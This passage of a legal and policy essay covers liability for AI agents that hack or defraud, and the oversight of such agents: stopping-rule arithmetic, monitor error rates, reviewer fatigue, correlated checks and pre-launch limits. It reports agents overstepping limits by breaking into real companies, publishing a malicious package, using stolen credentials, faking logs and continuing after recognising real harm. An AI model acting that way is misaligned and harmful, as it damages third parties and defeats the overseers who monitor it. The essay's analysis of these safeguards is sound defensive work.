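On 1 June 2026, before the breach, the Florida Attorney General (2026) filed a civil complaint that does not rely on the hacking laws. It accuses several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of deceiving consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state's requests include limits on collecting children's data and an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety.

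Florida has since asked for a temporary injunction that would go further, barring OpenAI from developing new models without third-party approval of their safeguards, according to Dickinson Wright. The state now also cites agents that have escaped their test environments and built message boards.

A deception claim can succeed without proof that OpenAI intended any harm, and a court can grant an injunction before a break-in happens. But the claim depends on what OpenAI told consumers. It would be weak against a company that promised nothing about its agents or honestly described the danger, even if the agents were just as dangerous. The link between misleading advertisements and an order to stop training models is also weak, and a court may prefer to order changes to the advertisements.

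### New rules that could fill the gap

Most of the existing claims require either intent or damage. The table compares five proposals and models that would loosen one of these requirements. The last column covers cases where somebody stopped the agent before it caused any loss.

| Rule | What it penalises | Who is liable | If somebody stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss; building one without reasonable safeguards | Operators and developers | Governments could sue to block attempts |
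| Florida's proposed penalties | Supplying an AI product that aids or abets a crime | AI companies | Probably nothing, unless a user has attempted a crime |
| Strict liability | Causing harm, even with due care | Mainly developers | Nothing, because nobody has suffered damage |
| Endangerment offence | Consciously creating an unreasonable risk | Whoever created the risk | Still an offence |
| Failure to prevent | Not having reasonable procedures to stop a wrong by someone acting for the company | The company | An offence if the wrong was complete before any loss |

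Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to install reasonable safeguards. This would fix the main weakness in the recklessness argument, because an operator could be liable without intending to enter anyone's computer.

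The objections to the bill are substantial. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, and Murphy says that the heads of AI companies could go to prison. American law seldom imprisons people for negligence, especially when the harm is financial. Every leading developer also has reason to know that its models can hack, so liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Bailey is concerned that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could address this by covering any program that chooses its own targets, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

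The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA offence. This is the part most relevant to averted harm, but it could be much narrower than it appears. If "attempt" keeps its ordinary meaning, an operator that never wanted a break-in has not attempted one, even if its agent is partway through breaching someone's firewall. To cover such a case, the bill would have to define an attempt by the agent's actions.

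The bill's political prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that several Republican senators at the September hearing stressed competition with China. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November.

Florida's proposal would do less about agents that act on their own, because aiding a crime normally requires another person to commit it. If the new offence still required intent, it would add little to the law Uthmeier is already using against OpenAI. Without that requirement, a chatbot company could be guilty for answering a burglar's innocent-looking question about opening hours. The state would need to say how specific the help must be and what the company should have noticed.

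Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, came close to this idea when he compared a company that loses control of its models to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The common law goes further than his example and holds a tiger's keeper liable for the injuries it causes even if he locked the cage properly, because keeping a tiger is dangerous however careful the keeper is.

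Whether the law treats an agent like a tiger or a dog should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that books train tickets hardly justifies strict liability, the rule for tigers. The case is much stronger for an agent that a developer has trained to attack software and then tests with its safeguards off. Strict liability would also spare courts from judging whether a particular test was reasonable, which is difficult when the developer has nearly all the evidence.

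The AI LEAD Act, a milder version of this idea, has been before Congress since September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue under federal law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises and strict liability. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which raises a question of fairness. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is valid if liability discourages useful products, but without liability the victims bear the losses.

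Strict liability has two other limits. First, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. Keith reports that panellists discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law under which nuclear plant operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident. Second, a company owes nothing for a near miss. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. The company would then pay for some of the risk it took, but only after someone had suffered the modest harm.

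Endangerment offences do not require anyone to be hurt. The Model Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. A developer that ran an uncontrolled agent on a hospital's network might commit this offence, but a developer whose agent threatened only data or money would not.

English health and safety law goes further by requiring employers to protect the public from risks so far as is reasonably practicable. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction although the prosecution had not proved that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria. A similar duty for AI companies would let a regulator prosecute a company for a dangerous test that harmed no one.

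Britain already has an endangerment offence for computers, which covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage to, for example, human welfare or the economy. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, so the offence fails for runaway agents much as the CFAA does. A new offence would have to concern the decision to run the agent. The main objection is vagueness, because almost any useful agent creates some risk, and a company cannot obey a law that does not specify how much risk is allowed.

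The "failure to prevent" offences are meant to answer that objection by making liability depend on the company's precautions. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Parliament created a similar offence for fraud, which has applied to large organisations since September 2025. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the fraud, and the company has a defence if its procedures were reasonable.

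As it stands, the fraud offence would not cover the payroll case, because the fraud must be committed by an employee or another "person" associated with the company. Parliament could extend the offence to conduct by an AI agent that would be fraud or hacking if a person had done the same thing knowingly. The extended offence could also cover some averted harm. Fraud under English law does not require anyone to pay, so the owner's firm might be liable as soon as its agent wrote to the clerk, even if the clerk spotted the fraud. The firm would escape conviction if it had limited what the agent could send and checked what the agent did.

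Of the five models, this one fits runaway agents best, because it holds the company responsible for its own precautions and does not require anyone to find intent in software. But the company often learns only at trial whether its procedures were good enough. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment firm, discovered bribes by its own staff, blocked the last payment and reported itself to the police. It argued that its controls were adequate for a firm of about thirty people, but a jury convicted it in 2018. That conviction might discourage an AI company from reporting an agent it had stopped, so a new offence would need to give credit for stopping the agent and reporting it.

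## Choosing the point at which to intervene

An operator can stop its own agent without proving that anyone has done wrong, so it can choose when to intervene. Waiting gives it more evidence but less time to prevent the harm. At 12:02 in the payroll case, the agent has only read a building firm's staff page, as salespeople and job applicants do every day. Stopping it there would prevent the whole theft, but an operator that stopped every agent reading a staff page would mostly stop agents doing legitimate work. By 17:01 the money is in a false account. The operator can now be almost sure of the theft, but the most it can do is help the bank recover part of the money.

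### A rule for stopping

Four quantities matter:

- **p** is the chance that the run is heading for harm.
- **L** is the loss if the harm happens.
- **s** is the share of that loss that stopping now would still prevent.
- **C** is the cost of stopping a run that turns out to be harmless.

If the run is harmful, stopping it saves sL. If it is harmless, stopping it wastes C. Stopping therefore pays, on average, when

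p × sL > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

**p > C / (C + sL).**

Suppose the payroll is worth $200,000 and stopping a harmless run costs $500 in lost time. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) Before the payment goes out, stopping the agent saves all the money, so s is 1 and the threshold is 500 / 200,500, or about 0.25%. The operator should stop the run if its chance of ending in theft is more than about 1 in 400. If the bank can recover only a fifth of the money after the payment, s falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 500 / 40,500, or about 1.2%.

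The value of s depends on when the stop takes effect, which may be long after the alarm. If nobody reads a 16:50 alarm until 17:10, the stop saves at most a fifth of the payroll. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that agents in the Hugging Face breach gained administrator control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's monitoring alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By then s was close to zero for the stolen source code, however certain anyone was of what had happened.

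The value of C depends on what "stopping" means. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that blocks risky steps by its coding agent. A wrong block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the job. If a retry costs ten cents, the probability threshold for blocking a step toward the payroll theft is about one in two million. An operator can therefore block a single step on slight suspicion and reserve more disruptive responses, such as shutting down every agent a customer runs, for stronger evidence.

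The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but the operator can sometimes stop the agent later. If another check will come before the money moves, the operator can let the agent continue for a few minutes and learn more without losing the chance to save the payroll. The best time to stop it is often just before s falls. But waiting lets the smaller harms of a break-in build up, and it relies on the later check working.

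### What an alarm proves

Suppose an operator handles a million runs, ten of which will cause harm unless someone intervenes. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a good monitor like this one, with a tiny error rate, produces far more false alarms than real ones.

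A 0.9% chance of harm still justifies a pause if each harmful run puts the whole payroll at stake. Pausing the 1,000 harmless runs costs $500,000, and pausing the nine harmful ones saves $1.8 million. The same alarm would not justify a pause after the payment, when pausing the nine harmful runs would save only $360,000.

Published error rates give some idea of how realistic this is. Anthropic found that its check on agent actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user allowed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. These rates are per action, whereas the table counts whole runs. If the monitor in the table had the same rates, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real, and a $500 pause would no longer be worth its cost, though a ten-cent retry still would.

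How often real runs go wrong is harder to establish. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real run triggered an alert at the highest severity level. That suggests serious trouble was rare among those agents, but the count excludes any problems the monitor missed.

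An alarm that justifies pausing a run is far from proof of intent. In the table, more than 99% of the people whose runs the monitor flagged have done nothing wrong. Even the nine real alarms show only where the runs were heading, which may not be what the users wanted. OpenAI calls its agents' actions in the Hugging Face breach unintended, so a policy of waiting for evidence that a person wanted the break-in would never have stopped them.

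### Why people cannot review every step

The obvious alternative to an unreliable alarm is to have a person approve every action. Reviewers would then have had to read the harmless steps of all the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because nobody could have given them only the actions involved in the breach. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the breach, covers 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, an average of 2.7 a minute. On 11 July, the busiest day, noze's daily count works out at 5.3 a minute. At 30 seconds an action, three people working round the clock could just about have kept up with the breach alone that day.

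People who review an agent's steps can also miss what is wrong with them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

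Anthropic was justifying a decision to make that check the default. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than Anthropic's finding that real users approve 97% of prompts, because most prompts are for harmless commands that should be approved.

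People who don't work in software may do better, but not reliably. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let 40% of the unrequested ones through.

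A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged for review. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. An alarm therefore helps only if reviewers act on it. If reviewers in the million-run example dismissed real alarms at that rate, they would stop only about five of the nine that the monitor caught.

A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have blocked whole categories, but for 81% of the rules they chose "ask me". When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Some people may be less careful about a prompt when they feel they have already set the limits, though the study doesn't establish this. The experiment is also limited because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and because buying a $12 travel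 insurance policy does little harm. Some people may approve the purchase because they want the insurance.

Approval prompts are often too frequent or too uninformative for users to review actions properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

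### Where to ask

If an operator can't review every step, a person should review the few where their answer matters most. These are mainly moves from one stage to the next and actions that can't be undone.

A change of stage is a point where the agent gains something it lacked before, such as a password, access to a new system or a helper. Hugging Face divides the agent's 17,613 actions into nine phases, so a check at the start of each would have meant nine decisions. However, it identified those phases afterwards from the whole record, while a monitor would have to recognise each change as it happened. Some changes are still easy to detect, such as a login to a system the agent has never used, which leaves a clear trace whatever the agent's purpose.

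When one agent hands work to another, a separate check has to happen at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task and no user asked for it. Anthropic explains that if a monitor covers only the second agent, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's request would normally be, so everything the second agent does looks authorised.

Irreversible actions are rare enough for people to review with some care. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and finds that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user who had to approve every irreversible action would answer eight prompts for every 1,000 actions the agent took. The figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation.

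An operator should count sending data out, publishing it and revealing a password as irreversible, along with deletion and payment. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had run every destructive command to the company's cloud service as a simulation, which changes nothing. A check that looked only for destruction would have found nothing to stop, even though the agents were also copying private source code, which can't be undone.

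Not every action on the list needs human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks the worst, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a human.

Agents can also ask less often if the user approves a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the remedies for fatigue. People seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts. Part of this gap may be due to taste, since a programmer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. An approved plan also offers no protection once the agent abandons it, so the agent should need new approval before any significant departure from it.

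Users can also watch an agent and step in when needed, without approving anything beforehand. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks like a reasonable way to supervise an agent while the user is at the keyboard, but it offers no protection when the user is away.

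### Checks that fail together

Adding a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the operator with a million runs buys a second monitor with the same error rates, and pauses a run only when both raise an alarm. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag about eight of the ten harmful runs and only one harmless run, so nearly 90% of double alarms will be real. If the two monitors always make the same mistakes, that share stays at 0.9%.

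The operator could instead pause a run when either monitor raises an alarm. If the monitors make mistakes independently, this lowers the chance of missing a harmful run from one in ten to one in a hundred, but causes about 2,000 false alarms. The chance of a miss stays at one in ten if both monitors miss the same harmful runs.

Results that Anthropic published suggest that people and automated checks tend to miss some of the same dangerous commands. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers would have helped more, but an operator shouldn't assume that human approval at the end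 of a process is an independent check.

Checks are more likely to be independent when they use different information. In Anthropic's system, one layer scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and another judges what the agent does. The second layer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages the agent has read or its explanations of its own behaviour. A planted instruction that deceives the agent therefore never reaches the second layer, and the agent cannot persuade that layer to approve its actions. Anthropic acknowledges that, because of this restriction, the second layer sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a detail such as the name of the job it is about to cancel.

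In the Hugging Face breach, checks could fail together in several ways. Agents had faked some logs, so ten monitors reading the same faked log would have been no better than one, but the victim's records were a separate source. Extra alarms will also not stop a test if they all go to the same on-call staff and those staff believe it is safe to continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

### Why attempt is the wrong trigger for a pause

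In the payroll case, pausing the agent only once its conduct amounts to an attempt in law would usually be far too late. The agent wrote its plan at 12:01, but under the tests for attempt the line falls somewhere between opening the false account at 12:06 and changing the payee at 12:33. Even if nine out of ten such plans turn out to be jokes, safety tests or scenes for a novel, the one-in-ten chance that a plan is real is forty times the threshold for a pause, though hardly any court would call the plan an attempt.

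The two thresholds differ because a wrongful conviction does far more harm than an unnecessary pause. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the stopping rule gives a threshold of 10 / (10 + 1), or 91%. Courts refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but most people would expect it to be near that figure. The same rule requires very little certainty before imposing a $500 delay.

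Criminal law sets a lower standard for stopping someone than for punishing him. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns peering into a shop window, about a dozen times between them. He suspected a robbery, stopped them and found guns. The US Supreme Court held that he could stop them and pat them down on reasonable suspicion, which is less than an arrest requires. An operator that pauses its own software interferes with much less than a person's liberty, so it should need even less suspicion to act.

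The legal line can also understate or overstate the danger. The owner who wanted only lower payroll costs has not attempted a theft, but his workers stand to lose the same wages as if he had. The man whose agent robs a decoy payroll may well be guilty of an attempt, but L is zero because there is no money to take. The security company that built the decoy might reasonably let the run continue to see what the agent does.

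There is also a practical reason to separate the decision to pause a run from the question of liability. If pausing a run meant accusing the customer of a crime, staff would rightly hesitate, since nearly all the customers would be innocent. Staff could more easily order a pause while the run is under way if it implied no accusation.

### Where the rule gives poor guidance

Nobody knows p with any precision. Suppose two engineers look at the same run, and one puts the chance of theft at 0.1% and the other at 5%. If the operator trusts them equally, it should use the average, 2.55%, which is ten times the threshold. Uncertainty therefore tends to favour a pause when L is much larger than C, because the higher estimate dominates the average. The operator should give that estimate equal weight only if there is some basis for it, since an operator that did so for every frightening guess would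 never let an agent finish.

The alert at OpenAI on 27 June is an example of this difficulty. If pausing the test for a few days would have cost $50,000 and a break-in at another company would have cost $5 million, pausing was worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above about 1%. Agents had just gained administrator access to the package server, so it is hard to see how anyone could have been confident that the chance was lower. But this is easier to judge with knowledge of what happened in July, and the staff on call may have thought the chance negligible.

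L, the loss from letting a run continue, is also easy to underestimate because a run can leave behind things that help later runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model found signing keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create a new administrator credential.

A very large L makes the rule almost useless. If a run could cause $10 billion of damage and a pause costs $500, the threshold is one in 20 million. No monitor can distinguish a run with that chance of disaster from one that is a hundred times safer, so the rule would stop every run. That is equivalent to not launching the agent, which may be the right decision. If the operator does launch it, they have to reduce L beforehand by limiting what the agent can reach. Counting only the damage that the agent could do with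 the access it actually has also makes it much harder to justify stopping any run by imagining a big enough catastrophe.

Small steps create the opposite problem. Suppose the payroll agent steals the $200,000 in 1,000 transfers of $200. If the monitor considers each transfer alone, a $500 pause is justified only when the chance of theft is above 71%, since 500 / (500 + 200) is 0.71. The threshold for the whole run is still 0.25%. The monitor must therefore add up both the losses and the evidence across the whole series. Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, as Fortune reports, but together they opened a path into its systems. Where several agents share the work, the series must include the actions of all of them.

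Frequent interruption makes C larger than it looks. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, a run of 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. That hardly matters if the agent can try again, but if each block interrupts a person, people start looking for a way round the check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. C therefore includes the chance that one more prompt will lead the user to approve the next dangerous command without reading it, or to switch the prompts off.

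## Setting limits before a run and monitoring it

Limits that an operator sets before launch keep working when nobody is watching, and they leave fewer decisions to monitors and tired reviewers. For example, an agent without access to a payroll system cannot change the payee, whatever it has planned. But the operator has to know that the limits are in place, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered that one of its own limits was not.

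### Anthropic's open test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were in fact connected to the internet. Three models then broke into real organisations:

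- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Each time it eventually recognised that the company was real, and each time it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
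- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It then worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to contact noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and had found all three incidents by the next day. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complains that the earliest went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

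Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six of them were involved in the three incidents. Before July, it had generally checked only a sample of test logs, after the tests ended. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶), and a sample of one in a hundred would have had a 6% chance.

A later assessment by Anthropic reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, in logs that even the full review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs. A quick scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

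Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it mostly blamed the setup, saying the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. To check this, it reran the models from points partway through the logs with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The research model, which had stopped on its own in the original run, usually continued attacking in the reruns. Anthropic now describes the models' conduct as reckless and their reading of the evidence as biased. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that a limit has failed and act as if it were still in place.

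### Limits to set before launch

The table applies six limits to the agent that the building firm's owner asked to lower his payroll costs.

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses | How failure shows | Evidence of reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task and scope | An agent that misunderstands what it may do | An agent that disregards its instructions | Actions in the log that the task did not call for | The written instructions |
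| Least necessary permissions | Misuse of access the agent never needed | Access the agent finds for itself | Use of a credential the operator did not issue | A list of permissions with a reason for each |
| Network isolation | Contact with outside systems | Harm inside the boundary, and unknown flaws in it | Traffic to outside addresses | Dated results of tests from before the run |
| Limits on spending and time | Large payments and endless runs | Harm that is cheap and quick | Repeated failed payments, or a run that hits its limit | The limits, with reasons for their size |
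| Human approval | Irreversible actions that look wrong | Harmful actions that look routine | Approvals that take a second or two | A record of what the reviewer saw and refused |
| A named person responsible | Checks that everyone leaves to someone else | Dangers that person knows nothing about | Alerts that nobody answers | Proof that the person had the power and time to act |

None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model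 a reason to treat a real website as simulated.

Stating the scope clearly helps with some models, but it works much better when a model misunderstands its limits than when it knowingly ignores them. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI had told its agents which target to attack, but some of those that broke into Hugging Face wrote that they were exceeding their authority and continued anyway.

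The task should also be possible. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because an agent that can't finish its task often looks for another way to do it. An agent needs a way to give up as well. In the January incident, the model broke into outside organisations after it was unable to abandon its task.

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each program only the access that its task requires. The cost-cutting agent needs to read one firm's payroll records for an afternoon. It doesn't need an email account or permission to change the records. If the owner likes one of its proposals, he can make the change himself. With only this access, the agent could not have written to the clerk or altered the wages, and preventing the theft would not have depended on anyone noticing it in progress.

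However, permissions restrict only the access an operator grants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had found in a public dataset, and Mythos 5 used credentials it had taken from a victim. An agent that logs in with a credential nobody gave it has almost certainly gone outside its task, so such a login is an unusually good warning sign for the operator.

Isolation needs to be tested because the people who set it up may be wrong about it. Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access. Even a simple test, such as trying to load any outside web page from inside Irregular's environment, would probably have revealed the open connection.

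It would not have revealed the weakness at OpenAI, where the connection was closed but the agents got through using a flaw nobody knew about. An operator needs a second barrier in case the first has such a flaw. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls under which breaking into one program or supporting service should not, by itself, open a path to the internet. Other agents, such as those that book travel, have to be online to do their work. In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Isolation cannot help when an agent is meant to have access, so the operator has to depend on narrow permissions and close monitoring.

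In a negligence claim, a dated record of a successful isolation test would be some of the best evidence an operator could have. Its absence would be hard to excuse, since the test takes so little effort. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk is "no longer hypothetical", though two such cases in nine days do not establish a pattern in the industry. Showing that few other companies ran such tests might not protect an operator, because American courts have not always accepted that defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court still held the owner responsible.

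Anthropic's new rules would be hard to use as evidence against Anthropic. Federal courts generally don't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. A claimant could still use the rules as evidence against another company.

Spending limits are simple to set, for example by giving the agent a prepaid card instead of the firm's bank account. They help less when the agent can do harm without spending money. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried several ways to get money for the number, and when they all failed, it found a free email service instead. A time limit might have helped more. The seven runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have cut all of them short, though perhaps not before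 the harm.

An approval requirement is most reliable when the system that receives the agent's request enforces it. Suppose the payroll company will not change where wages go until the owner enters a code from his own phone. The agent can't supply the code, and the company can tell the owner in the same message that part of his workers' wages will go to the firm. An approval prompt in the agent's own software is less reliable because the owner can switch it off.

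The last limit in the table is a named employee's signature on a statement that the environment is sealed. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the connection before the tests, but neither discovered that it was open. An employee who had to sign such a statement would have had a reason to check. The signature doesn't help if that person can't delay the test or has too many statements to sign that day to check each one. It may then do little more than provide someone to blame, like the safety driver in the Uber case.

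### Agents that refuse to break the law

The limits described so far are external to the agent and do not depend on how it behaves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building a limit into the agent itself, by designing it to refuse illegal actions even when its user orders them or would profit from them. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it, and they expect a market for such agents.

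Older proposals of this kind were difficult to carry out because somebody had to translate each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and court decisions. They propose that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights. They respond to the objection that an agent is only a tool by comparing agents to knives. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but they argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

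O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to obey only some laws, giving priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law over minor rules such as those against jaywalking. They think the case for this requirement is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials, because the state and its officials often cannot be sued afterwards. A government agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. They are unsure about private companies and suggest milder rules for them, such as a duty to disclose which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it does so.

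This proposal would help most when no person intends the crime, as with the owner who wanted lower costs. A law-following agent would refuse to deceive the clerk, whatever the owner intended.

Most crimes require a mental state, which is a problem here too. If software has no mental states, it can never commit fraud, so a duty not to commit fraud would not constrain it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply, much as Gervais and Nay do, that courts could infer an agent's intent from outward evidence. It is easier for a designer to train the agent to avoid anything that would be a crime if a person did it knowingly. This doesn't require deciding what the agent knows.

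An agent also has to decide what the law is when lawyers disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out some things that affect verdicts, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. They also worry that one judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country at once, and suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such cases first.

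A law-following agent that gets the facts wrong could commit a crime and still believe it had obeyed the law. Early in its run, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would not be acceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and published the package.

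Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on something that isn't a legal person. Spain already fines investment funds that have no legal personality, and could in principle do the same to an AI agent with ring-fenced assets. She objects on technical grounds that nobody has a reliable method for making an agent obey any rule, legal or moral, and that a capable agent may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. She also thinks an agent that follows the letter of the law will find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. Having it follow the spirit instead would require it to judge what the law is for, which brings back the arguments about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid.

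The dilemma is real, but it is less damaging for the crimes in this field than for areas such as tax, because the letter and the spirit of a rule against breaking into strangers' computers differ little. The point about testing is harder to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that agents will not follow the law by default, and Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning that its models might misbehave this badly. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing whether behaviour changes with the setting, and monitoring after release.

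Even complete obedience to the law would not prevent a good deal of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the law as necessary but not sufficient for safe AI, and asks whether an agent should carry out unjust laws. A failure would appear as a difference between what the agent refuses in tests and what it does in real runs. An operator that had measured its agent's refusals would have some evidence of care, but much less than one that had also limited what the agent could reach.

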